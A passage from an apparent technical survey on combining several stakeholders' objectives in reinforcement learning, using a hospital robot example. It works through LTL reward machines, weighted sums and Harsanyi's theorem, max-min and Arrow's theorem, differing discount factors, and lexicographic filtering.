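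*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* extends this to every LTL formula. When the designer knows which transitions are possible, the construction identifies regions of the product where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula. Because the agent could also stay in such a region without doing what the formula requires, the machine gives reward only if the agent settles on one prescribed action in each state there. This preserves the best policy but distorts the ranking of policies, since another policy could satisfy the formula just as reliably with different actions and receive a lower average reward.

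The machine also has to read the environment's states and actions directly, because labels alone are not enough, as Alur and colleagues had already shown. A hospital with a different floor plan would need a new machine, even if its stakeholders used the same formulas.

With such a translation, a learner can find the best policy in the limit but cannot know when learning is complete. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a finite number of steps only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. In their example, one action leads to the goal with probability p per attempt, and another leads to a dead end with the same probability. Until the learner reaches one of them, it can only guess which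 action is which. If p is one in a million, 10,000 attempts give it about a 1 per cent chance of finding out, and for any number of attempts, p can be so small that the learner will probably not find out.

Events far in the future barely affect a discounted return, which is why discounted rewards allow such guarantees and also why they cannot express the officer's absolute rule. A shift of fixed length allows such guarantees too, because every formula is either satisfied or violated by the end of the shift.

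### Why the rest of the ranking matters

Subramani and colleagues defend the stricter test because training often stops short of the best policy. An objective that ranks imperfect policies correctly is then more likely to guide the agent well than one that correctly identifies only the best policy.

Having several stakeholders adds another reason, because a compromise may be some people's second or third choice. In the earlier table of three policies, the nurse ranked C first, then A (0.90), then B (0.60), and A had the highest sum of the stakeholders' probabilities. Suppose a translation keeps C as the nurse's best policy but lowers her score for A from 0.90 to 0.50. A's total falls from 1.90 to 1.50, below B's 1.80, so the hospital chooses B, although nobody's favourite has changed.

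Preserving the nurse's whole ranking would not prevent this. If her score for A were 0.70, her order would still be C, A, B, but A's total would be 1.70 and B would win again. Her ranking is enough for a rule that gives her strict priority, but a rule that adds scores requires the scores themselves to be right. So even the stricter test of expressiveness is too weak for some aggregation rules.

### Policies with memory

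Subramani and colleagues consider only memoryless policies, which choose each action from the current state alone, because common learning algorithms produce them. The hospital needs policies with memory, but the separations above still hold. If a formalism cannot produce some ranking of the memoryless policies, it cannot produce any ranking of all policies that puts the memoryless ones in that order.

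The positive results are less secure. One of the more powerful formalisms ranks policies by how often they make each transition, with later steps discounted. Among memoryless policies, it can express everything that a reward machine can. But consider two policies with memory that each toss a coin every morning to pick a charger. In the evening, one uses the same charger again and the other switches. Under both policies, each charger gets half the visits every morning and every evening, so this formalism must rank them equally. A reward machine that gives reward for switching can rank the second policy higher. For policies with memory, Subramani and colleagues give only a partial table of results.

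The hospital could avoid the issue by working in the product of the environment and the reward machines, where memoryless policies and ordinary rewards are enough. Reward machines therefore have an advantage over ordinary rewards only when the designer is not allowed to add memory to the state.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

A single formula cannot distinguish the nurse's three outcomes, but two formulas can. Adalat and Belardinelli let a designer attach a reward to each of several formulas. A reward of 1 for "eventually at the bedside" and another of 1 for "eventually at the bedside or the desk" would give a total of 2 for reaching the bedside, 1 for reaching only the desk and 0 for reaching neither.

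Their graded version of LTLf achieves the same with one formula. If m has the value 1 for a bedside delivery, 0.5 for the desk and 0 otherwise, then the value of F m ranks all three outcomes. But the nurse now has to supply numbers as well as a ranking, because an agent that maximises expected value will treat a certain delivery to the desk as equal to a coin toss between the bedside and no delivery. If she much prefers the certain delivery, the desk should have a value higher than 0.5.

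Graded operators also discard information. Because "always" keeps only the lowest value, a robot that is dirty for one step scores the same as one that is equally dirty all day. Likewise, raising the higher of two values joined by "and" does not change the score.

Someone also has to define the graded labels for each environment. For a pole balanced on a cart, Adalat and Belardinelli use a label that is 1 when the pole is upright and falls evenly to 0 as it tilts to about 12 degrees. Agents learning to swing up a pendulum averaged 72 per cent task completion over training with graded labels and 45 per cent with true-or-false ones. Graded labels gave the higher average in 11 of 12 environments. The exception was a small grid called Frozen Lake, where graded labels averaged 59 per cent and true-or-false ones 62. Adalat and Belardinelli note that on grids, a label based on distance can mislead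 the agent because it ignores obstacles. The environments' original hand-written rewards, some of which used information the agent could not observe, still did better than the graded monitors in nine of the 12.

If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor blocks the rewards from all other formulas, including other people's, for the rest of the trace. Adalat and Belardinelli classify a formula as a safety formula if it contains no strong until after rewriting. The officer's formula qualifies because it uses the weak until, but the nurse's does not because it uses the strong one. A single breach of the officer's formula would therefore block the nurse's rewards, while early laundry, which violates the nurse's formula, would not affect the officer's. If the nurse dropped her demand that the medicine must arrive at some point, her formula would also qualify, and violating it would block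 the officer's rewards.

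## Combining objectives by a weighted sum

Once each stakeholder's wish has a reward machine, the simplest way to combine the wishes is to multiply each person's reward by a weight and add the results. If Jᵢ(π) is stakeholder i's expected return under policy π, and wᵢ is that person's weight, the agent maximises

J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + wₖJₖ(π).

If everyone has the same discount factor, this total is the expected return of a single Markovian reward on the product of the environment and the machines, so any ordinary planning or learning algorithm can maximise it. For each of the hospital's three policies, the table repeats the satisfaction probabilities and adds their sum and lowest value.

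| Policy | Nurse | Officer | Manager | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, policy A has the higher weighted sum, although it fails to meet the manager's wish in nine shifts out of ten. Policy B ranks higher under the max-min rule, which ranks policies by their lowest value. The hospital therefore needs a reason to prefer one rule to the other.

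### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A policy is a lottery in this sense, because it gives each possible trace a probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three assumptions:

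1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that some assignment of numbers to outcomes, called a utility function, ranks lotteries by their expected value.
2. The group's ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If someone also finds it strictly better, so does the group.

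It follows that a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights, represents the group's ranking.

To see why, suppose the hospital tosses a fair coin before each shift to choose between A and B. The three people's values are then 0.75, 0.75 and 0.35, halfway between their values for A and for B. The group obeys the same axioms, so its value for the coin toss must also be halfway between its values for A and B. The third assumption requires the group to be indifferent whenever all three people are, so the group's value depends only on their three values. It is therefore a function of three numbers that turns every mixture of inputs into the same mixture of outputs, and the only such functions are weighted sums, possibly with a constant added.

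Max-min violates the independence axiom. If the hospital follows A in 20 per cent of shifts and C in the rest, the values are 0.94, 0.42 and 0.42. The lowest is 0.42, compared with 0.10 under A alone and 0.30 under C alone. A hospital that used max-min would therefore prefer choosing between A and C at random to following either one, which the axiom rules out.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the theorem to agents that act over time. Pitis points out that the same weights must apply in every state. For example, the hospital could not give the nurse extra weight at night. If medicine matters more at night, her own utility function has to reflect that. Pitis also uses a weaker third assumption, which only requires the group to be indifferent when everyone is. The weights can then be negative, so the group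 can count a sociopath's preferences against an option.

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose the manager wrongly believes that the lifts fail every other day, and so prefers a policy that avoids them. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's wishes with a single set of probabilities, such as the agent's own. Satisfaction probabilities computed from one model of the hospital already meet this condition. The manager may then object to a policy that serves the manager's wish better than the alternatives. Greaves cites an argument that such cases are acceptable because people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts.

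### What rankings leave out

Harsanyi's theorem requires numerical utilities. If the three stakeholders provide only rankings, majority voting produces a cycle, because two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. The procedure must accept any combination of individual rankings and always produce a group ranking, possibly with ties. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group must as well. No single person's strict preferences may always prevail. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

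A weighted sum depends on the sizes of people's scores, which Arrow's framework excludes. As in the earlier example of the nurse's scores, the policy with the highest sum can change even if nobody's ranking of the policies does.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if each person has a utility function but the functions have no common scale. This is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem, which shows that suitable weights exist for a given set of preferences. Arrow asked for a procedure that works for every set of preferences, so a procedure based on weights would have to specify how to choose them each time. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider comparable information about well-being the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result.

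Another approach is for people to grade the options, for instance as good, acceptable or poor, and to rank them by median grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, but everyone has to mean the same thing by each grade. If the hospital treated the satisfaction probabilities as grades, the medians would be 0.90 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.50 for C. A would win, even if the manager's probability under A fell to zero.

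### Choosing the weights

Expected utility theory determines a person's utility function only up to its scale and starting point. As Greaves explains, the theorem therefore supports weighted sums but does not determine the weights. Multiplying the nurse's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the group's ranking unchanged.

If the weights stay equal, however, the design of the reward machines can determine which policy is chosen. Suppose the nurse's machine gives a reward of 10 for a delivery instead of 1. Her ranking of the policies stays the same, but the sums become 10.0 for A, 7.2 for B and 10.3 for C, so C now has the highest sum. Now suppose her reward is 1 again, and the officer's machine gives a penalty of 1 for a breach, so that the officer's value for each policy is the satisfaction probability minus 1. The ranking by sums stays the same, but the lowest values become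 −0.10 for A, −0.40 for B and −0.70 for C, so max-min now chooses A.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a sum requires comparing one person's gains with another's losses, while max-min requires comparing how well off different people are.

Satisfaction probabilities avoid such accidents of reward design, because 0 always means the formula is certain to fail and 1 means it is certain to hold. But they don't measure how much each person cares. With equal weights, the hospital counts one more shift with the medicine on time as much as one more shift with a second charge. B would win if the hospital gave the manager more than 1.2 times the weight of each of the others. C would win if it gave the nurse more than four times the weight of each of the others.

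How people write their formulas also affects their influence. The nurse's formula, (¬l) U m, is equivalent to the conjunction of F m (the medicine arrives) and (¬l) W m (no laundry comes before the medicine). If she submits these two formulas separately, each with a weight of 1, she can contribute up to 2 to the sum, while the others can contribute only 1 each.

Another convention assigns 0 to each person's worst available policy and 1 to their best. On these scales, the sums are about 1.86 for A, 1.50 for B and 1.80 for C. If the hospital then withdraws B, the scales change and the sums become 2 for C and 1 for A, although nobody has changed their mind about either policy. Satisfaction probabilities don't have this problem, because their endpoints don't depend on which policies are available.

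Both conventions treat any two fully satisfied people as equally well off. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that this may be unfair. In the encyclopedia's example, one person is content with cheap food and another only with caviar, and it is doubtful that they are equally well off when each gets what they want. In the hospital, a stakeholder would benefit from having demanding wishes. If the manager asked for four charges per shift, the robot would have to spend much more time charging to raise the manager's score by the same amount. The hospital therefore has to justify its weights on grounds other than the probabilities, such as the harm that a missed dose or a missed charge would cause.

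### When one reward can replace several

Harsanyi's theorem is about how a group should rank lotteries. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a very similar answer to the technical question of when a single reward can replace several. They consider an agent with k Markovian rewards and any rule that ranks policies by their k expected returns. They prove (Theorem 1) that if a single Markovian reward, with the same states and discount factor, ranks all memoryless policies exactly as the rule does, then a weighted sum of the k rewards also gives that ranking.

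The proof describes each policy by a list of numbers, one for each pair of a state and an action. Each number is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes that action in that state. The expected return of any Markovian reward is a linear function of this list. If a single reward reproduces the group's ranking, it must give the same expected return to any two policies that everyone values equally. If a linear function takes equal values at two points whenever each of k other linear functions does, it is a weighted sum of those k functions, apart from a possible constant. Harsanyi's theorem covers every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, whereas Skalse and Abate's covers infinite traces and only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

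They then examine four rules that are not weighted sums. The last column of the table lists the exceptional cases in which a single reward can replace the rule.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first person's value, with each later person's used only to break ties | All the rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly the reverse order |
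| Max-min | By the lowest value | The same person has the lowest value under every policy |
| Thresholds met | By the number of people whose value reaches a set threshold | Each threshold is one that every policy reaches or that none does |
| Constrained | By the first person's value below a threshold, and by the second person's among policies that reach it | Every policy reaches the threshold, none does, or both people rank policies identically |

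Skalse and Abate's formal definition of the third rule has its comparison reversed, but their explanation makes the intended rule clear. Their result for max-min also omits a case. If everyone ranks the policies identically, ranking them by the lowest value anyone receives gives the same order, so any one person's reward can represent the max-min objective, even if different people have the lowest value under different policies.

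These exceptions are little help to the hospital. In most of them, one person's reward determines the whole ranking of policies, and in the threshold case all policies tie. For instance, if the manager asked for so many charges that the manager's probability was the lowest under every policy, max-min would maximise the manager's probability and ignore the other two people.

In the hospital, the rules select different policies. Lexicographic priority for the nurse selects C. A threshold of 0.6 for everyone selects B, which meets it for all three people, while a threshold of 0.9 selects A, which meets it for two. Maximising the nurse's probability selects A if the officer's probability must be at least 0.5, and C if the manager's must be at least 0.5.

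With suitable weights, a weighted sum can also select any of the three policies. Skalse and Abate show that for any memoryless policy without randomness, some Markovian reward makes it optimal. But the designer would have to know the right policy before writing the reward. A weighted sum also cannot reproduce the rest of max-min's ranking. Max-min ranks the mixture of A and C above both A and C, whereas any weighted sum gives the mixture a value between theirs.

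Subramani and colleagues point out that some lexicographic rankings cannot be represented by any numerical score, however complicated. Suppose the nurse's and the officer's values can each vary continuously and independently. Each value for the nurse would then need its own interval of scores, to leave room for the officer's preferences. These intervals can't overlap, and only countably many of them fit on the number line, which is too few for the uncountably many values the nurse's objective can take.

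An agent can still follow some of these rules without reducing them to one reward. If the rule is a smooth function of the expected returns, Skalse and Abate propose estimating how each return changes with the policy's parameters and adjusting the policy to raise the combined score. They don't test this method. To make max-min smooth, they replace the lowest value with an average that gives low values more weight:

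J_soft = (Σ Jᵢe^(−αJᵢ)) / (Σ e^(−αJᵢ))

With α = 0, this is the ordinary mean, which selects A. With α = 1, it selects B, which scores 0.60 against 0.51 for C and 0.48 for A. Larger values of α bring it closer to the true minimum but can make the score fall when one person's value rises. With α = 10, A scores about 0.10, and raising the nurse's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 would lower that score slightly, because her value would then get less weight in the average. This cannot happen with satisfaction probabilities if α is at most 1.

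### What more memory can repair

Adding memory to the state made the nurse's, officer's and manager's objectives Markovian. Whether more memory could do the same for max-min depends on whether the rule applies to individual traces or to expected values. Subramani and colleagues call a rule "inner" if it scores each trace before the expectation is taken, and "outer" if it combines the expected values.

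In the hospital, memory is enough to apply an inner rule. At the end of a shift, the states of the three machines record which wishes the robot has fulfilled, so a reward on the last step can be any function of the three results. If the reward is the number of fulfilled wishes, its expected value is the sum of the three probabilities. The equal-weight sum of 1.90 for A therefore means that A fulfils 1.9 wishes per shift on average. Using the lowest of the three truth values as the reward is the same as joining the three formulas with "and".

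Other inner rules may need more memory. For example, if a rule depends on how much reward each person has received so far, the state must include those totals, which can take infinitely many values in an endless run.

An inner rule can also lead to a different choice than the outer rule it resembles. Suppose the hospital gives 4 points for fulfilling the nurse's wish, 2 for the officer's and 1 for the manager's. Because 4 is more than 2 + 1, these points rank individual shifts in strict order of priority. But the expected totals are 5.5 for A, 4.2 for B and 4.9 for C, so the robot follows A, while lexicographic priority over the probabilities selects C.

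The outer max-min rule cannot be written as a single reward, even if that reward can depend on the whole history. Suppose that on a busy day the robot has time for either the nurse's wish or the manager's, and it tosses a fair coin to decide. Each wish has a 0.5 probability of being fulfilled, so the minimum of the expected values is 0.5. But on any given day one person gets nothing, so the expected minimum is 0. The table compares the coin toss with two other policies. The last row instead assumes a day when the robot can serve both people or neither.

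| Policy | Nurse | Manager | Minimum of the expected values | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve the nurse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to serve one of them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to serve both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The outer rule prefers tossing a coin to choose between serving the nurse and serving the manager over always serving either one. A score on traces cannot reproduce this preference, because the expected score of the coin toss is the average of the other two expected scores and cannot exceed both. This holds however much of the history the score uses.

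Skalse and Abate suggest that max-min fails partly because the best policy may need memory. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses which of two people to give a unit of reward, and its best choice may depend on who has received more so far. This is true of an inner rule, but under the outer rule they define, a memoryless policy that tosses a coin at every step already achieves the best possible minimum. More generally, when all the rewards have the same discount factor, for any policy with memory, some randomised memoryless policy has the same expected returns. The outer rule fails because it is not linear, and Theorem 1 still applies if the model is given a larger state.

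Each version of max-min violates one of Harsanyi's assumptions. The outer rule violates the second, that the group obeys expected utility theory, because it ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results. The economist Peter Diamond defended this kind of preference in 1967, on the grounds that a coin toss gives both people a fair chance. The inner rule obeys expected utility theory but violates the third assumption. The last two policies in the table are equally good for the nurse and equally good for the manager, but the inner rule ranks the one that serves both or neither above the other. Under that policy the nurse and the manager always end up equally well off, and Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject the third assumption.

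A hospital that wants to give people fair chances should therefore use the outer rule, and one that wants equal results in each shift should use the inner rule. A hospital that accepts all three of Harsanyi's assumptions has to use a weighted sum. With equal weights, the sum is 1 for every policy in the table, so the hospital would have no reason to toss the coin.

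## Stakeholders who discount the future at different rates

A weighted sum of expected returns is the return of a single Markovian reward if everyone has the same discount factor, but people often differ in how much they mind delay. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has, on average, about 50 per cent more years left to live than he does. She therefore has more reason to save. An agent that manages the couple's money by adding up their discounted returns can make a plan and later abandon it, even though neither spouse's preferences have changed.

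### A plan that the agent keeps postponing

To illustrate the problem, Pitis describes an agent that has two objectives, work and play, and chooses one each day. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent gives each objective a weight of 1. Pitis presents the objectives as two motives of one person, but they could equally belong to two stakeholders.

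| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, so the agent plays. The next day the four totals are the same, so it plays again and plans to start work the day after. It repeats this every day and so plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

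To carry out the best plan, the agent has to remember that it has already had its day of play. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that needs no such memory, so the combined objective must be non-Markovian. Unlike the nurse's wish, which depended on history from the start, the objectives for work and play are each Markovian, and the dependence on history appears only when the agent adds them.

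### Why fixed weights fail

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem keeps the assumptions of Pitis's version of Harsanyi's theorem: each person and the group obey expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is. It also assumes that each person's preferences are dynamically consistent, and it adds two requirements for the group's preferences:

1. They are dynamically consistent. If two plans begin with the same action, the group's preference between them today is the same as its preference between the remaining parts after that action.
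2. The group has a ranking for every possible combination of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can make a difference to it.

No group preference meets all these conditions if there are at least three policies and none of them is a mixture of the other two.

The proof compares two plans that begin with the same action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which two people will prefer the rest of the first plan to the rest of the second, once that action is over. The immediate reward is the same under both plans, so today these differences are worth γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is a weighted sum, so its difference today is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. But the group also has its own discount factor γ, which it applies to tomorrow's weighted sum. The two calculations must agree:

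w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

If the second person is indifferent between the plans, D₂ is 0 and the equation requires γ = γ₁. If only the first person is indifferent, it requires γ = γ₂. The group's discount factor would therefore have to equal both γ₁ and γ₂.

Suitable plans exist because the two people may rank three policies in opposite orders. If they do, one person is indifferent between the middle policy and some mixture of the top and bottom policies, while the other person still prefers one of these options to the other.

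### Letting the weights change

The equation has a solution if the group may use different weights tomorrow. Writing these as w₁′ and w₂′, the requirement becomes

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁′D₁ + w₂′D₂),

which holds for all plans if wᵢ′ = wᵢγᵢ/γ. At each step, the agent multiplies each stakeholder's weight by that stakeholder's discount factor. It also divides all the weights by γ, but this does not affect which plan is best.

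Without that division, the weights on the second day of the example are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work, as it planned to.

The agent needs one extra number per objective to record how much its weight has changed. Adding these numbers to the state makes the combined reward Markovian again, much as the product construction does by adding the states of reward machines. The resulting state space is far smaller than if the agent stored the whole history, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

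Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, had already derived the same rule for an economic planner. They show that it is equivalent to keeping the weights constant and measuring everyone's return from the first day. When the agent calculated its total on the first day, it multiplied the next day's play by 0.5 and work by 0.9. The changing weights preserve those factors, whereas an agent that resets the weights to be equal every morning discards them.

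The rule also shifts influence towards patient stakeholders. After ten days, the weight on play is less than 0.3 per cent of the weight on work.

### How much memory the agent needs

Under this rule, a finite reward machine can only approximate the combined reward, though Pitis does not discuss reward machines. The ratio between the weights on play and work is (5/9)ᵗ after t days, so it takes a new value every day, but a finite reward machine can output only finitely many different rewards.

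One bit is still enough to find the best policy in this example. Suppose a machine with a discount factor of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.3 for work on any day and 0.5 for play on the first day only. Its best policy is to play once and then work. But it assigns two days of play followed by work a value of 2.93 instead of the true 3.18, which wrongly places that plan below working forever, at 3.00. A machine that counts ten days before it stops rewarding play gives every plan's value to within 0.001. The size of the machine therefore depends on whether the hospital needs only the best policy or also accurate values for the others.

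*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite counter is always enough memory for the best policy. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it once, at a cost of $1 million each, after which it earns each of them $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice would renovate immediately and Bob never would.

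| When they renovate | Alice | Bob | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best policy is to wait two years, which requires the agent to count. A memoryless agent can do better than 13.50 by choosing at random. If it renovates with probability 1/4 each year, the total is 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues' text gives 1/4 as the probability of waiting, but their total is correct only if it is the probability of renovating.)

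In general, the best policy eventually does whatever is best for the most patient stakeholder, and uses the others' preferences, in order of patience, to break ties. The closer the discount factors are, the longer this takes. In the work-and-play example, the agent switches to work after one day. If the discount factor for play were 0.89 instead of 0.5, it would play for 46 days first.

Bahmani and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time as long as no two discount factors are extremely close. In their tests on models with 30 states and two stakeholders, the algorithm took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, and less than 0.02 seconds when it was about four times the other. But if the agent is restricted to memoryless policies, deciding whether any such policy reaches a given total is NP-hard.

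### The authority of the first day

An agent that follows the changing weights carries out the plan that was best on the first day. As Pitis points out, this means the first day's preferences determine everything that happens later. Whether this is fair depends on who the stakeholders are and why time is counted from that day.

Millner and Heal defend keeping the planner's original weights when the group of people is fixed. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday, and a planner gives each half. Ten years later, the impatient Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner who resets the weights would take some of Bertha's savings to make their shares equal again. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha, and the date of the inheritance is a natural point from which to measure what each twin has received.

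The case is weaker when the people change. Millner and Heal also describe a country that discovers oil, where each generation decides how much to extract. They expect each generation to apply its own weights, since earlier generations can no longer object. A hospital robot may serve successive nurses and managers. If an impatient manager leaves after a year, the role has almost no weight left, and the hospital has to decide whether the new manager should inherit that weight or start afresh.

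Treating every day equally does not solve the problem either. Pitis considers choosing the fixed policy with the highest average value over all days, which in the example is to work forever. But playing on the first day only would raise that day's total from 3.00 to 3.20 without lowering any later day's total.

Pitis's compromise, called historical discounting, gradually reduces the influence of earlier days. At each step, the new weight is

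η × (wᵢγᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × (the stakeholder's current starting weight).

With η = 1, the agent keeps to the first day's plan, and with η = 0 it uses fresh weights every day.

To test the compromise, Pitis supposes that the agent's preferences change gradually over the first ten days, from valuing constant play to valuing occasional play, at most one day in ten, with a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows the resulting behaviour and its value by the first day's standards.

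| η | Behaviour | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then one day in 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 days, then one day in 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play one day in 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play one day in 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the agent still adopts the new preferences eventually, and the loss, as valued on the first day, is only 0.002. The loss is small because rewards more than 50 days away are worth very little on the first day. It would be larger if the stakeholders were more patient or their preferences changed sooner.

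The derivation fixes only the ratios between the weights, not the group's own discount factor, γ, so any value of γ gives the same plan when η = 1. Pitis suggests several ways to choose γ, such as using the highest individual discount factor or rescaling the weights to add up to 1 at each step, but leaves the choice open as an ethical question. With historical discounting, the choice can change what the agent does, because γ affects how much the old weights count against the new ones. In the original example with η = 0.55, the agent plays forever if γ is the highest individual factor, but plays for three days and then works if the weights are rescaled.

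### What economists mean by time consistency

Jackson and Yariv found a similar conflict in economics. In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience 0.8, and they choose jointly by adding their utilities. They prefer 10 units of utility each today to 15 each tomorrow, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv call this present bias, and they prove that a weighted sum always produces it when people share a utility function but have different discount factors.

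Their main theorem covers any sufficiently smooth group utility function, not just weighted sums, when all members experience the same stream of outcomes. If the function respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent in their sense, it must use the discount factor of one member. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member is a dictator.

A compromise discount factor fails because it can lead the group to reject a change that everyone wants. Suppose one person has a discount factor of 0, another has 1, and the group uses 1/2. A change adds 1 unit of utility today, removes 6 tomorrow and adds 6 the day after. Both people gain 1 unit by their own standards, but the group calculates 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects the change.

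Majority voting can produce a cycle here, as it did with the hospital's three policies. Suppose a third person with a discount factor of 1/2 joins the group, and an alternative change adds 2 units today, removes 6 tomorrow and adds 3 the day after. Majorities then prefer the original change to no change, the alternative to the original, and no change to the alternative.

Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency is too strict. The definition combines two conditions. Stationarity means that delaying both options equally never changes the group's preference between them. Time invariance means that the group ranks possible futures in the same way on every date. Together these conditions guarantee that the group will keep to its plans, but it can also do so when neither holds. Constantine and Patience prefer the larger, later reward when both options are a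 day away. If they reset their weights the next day, they will take the 10 units. If they instead change their weights to 0.5 and 0.8, they will value the 10 units at 13 and the later reward at 13.35, so they will wait as they intended. Pitis's impossibility theorem can be avoided in the same way, because it also assumes that the group's preferences do not depend on history.

The distinction affects how to read Jackson and Yariv's laboratory results. Each of 60 subjects made 38 choices that determined the payoffs of groups of three other people. Coloured tokens stood for payments in different periods, and each group member's exchange rates for the colours represented a discount factor. In one choice, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the subject chose between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second. The earlier payment gave the group a higher total, 290 against 256.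 When both payments came a period later, the larger one did, 216 against 196. Three quarters of the subjects were present-biased, and only one was time-consistent.

These results show that people violate stationarity when they choose for others with different discount factors. Millner and Heal point out that the results do not show that people abandon their plans, because no subject made a choice, waited for the first period to pass and then chose again. They also cite a study of household spending that rejected a model with a common discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for one in which the weights change as Millner and Heal's rule requires.

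Groups that can talk may also behave differently from a single planner. Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2025), in *Patience and time consistency in collective decisions*, tested individuals and groups, partly through repeated measurements over time. Individuals were neither patient nor consistent, while groups whose members could tell each other how they intended to vote were patient and highly consistent.

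### Objectives without discounting

None of these papers considers satisfaction probabilities, but the hospital can avoid the problem by using them without discounting. Every stakeholder's discount factor is then 1, so the rule never changes the weights. A robot that replans mid-shift will keep to its original plan if it uses the same weights and remembers the states of the three machines.

The drawback is that the formulas don't reward speed. Under the nurse's formula, medicine that arrives after five hours is as good as medicine that arrives after five minutes, as long as no laundry comes first. If she cares about the delay, the formula has to include it, for instance as a deadline. She could also submit several formulas with successive deadlines and give each a weight.

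Another solution is to give everyone the same discount factor below 1. Pitis asks whether there is an "objective" time preference that could justify this, but leaves the question open. The analogy is to overriding people's mistaken beliefs with a shared set of probabilities, and it is doubtful because impatience is not obviously a mistake. If the discount factor comes from the learning algorithm and not from the stakeholders, the designer can use the same factor for every machine without overriding anyone's preferences.

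## Ranking objectives by priority

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in charging can make up for a missed dose of medicine. A hospital that objects to this can instead rank the objectives and compare policies in lexicographic order, by the first objective, and by each later one only if the policies tie on all earlier ones. A single reward generally cannot reproduce the whole ranking of policies, but an agent can still look for the highest-ranked policy.

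### Filtering the policies, with and without slack

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policies by repeated filtering. The filter starts with the set Π₀ of all policies. Step i keeps the policies whose value for objective i is within a chosen slack εᵢ of the best value still available:

Πᵢ = {π in Πᵢ₋₁ : max Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}, with the maximum over all π′ in Πᵢ₋₁.

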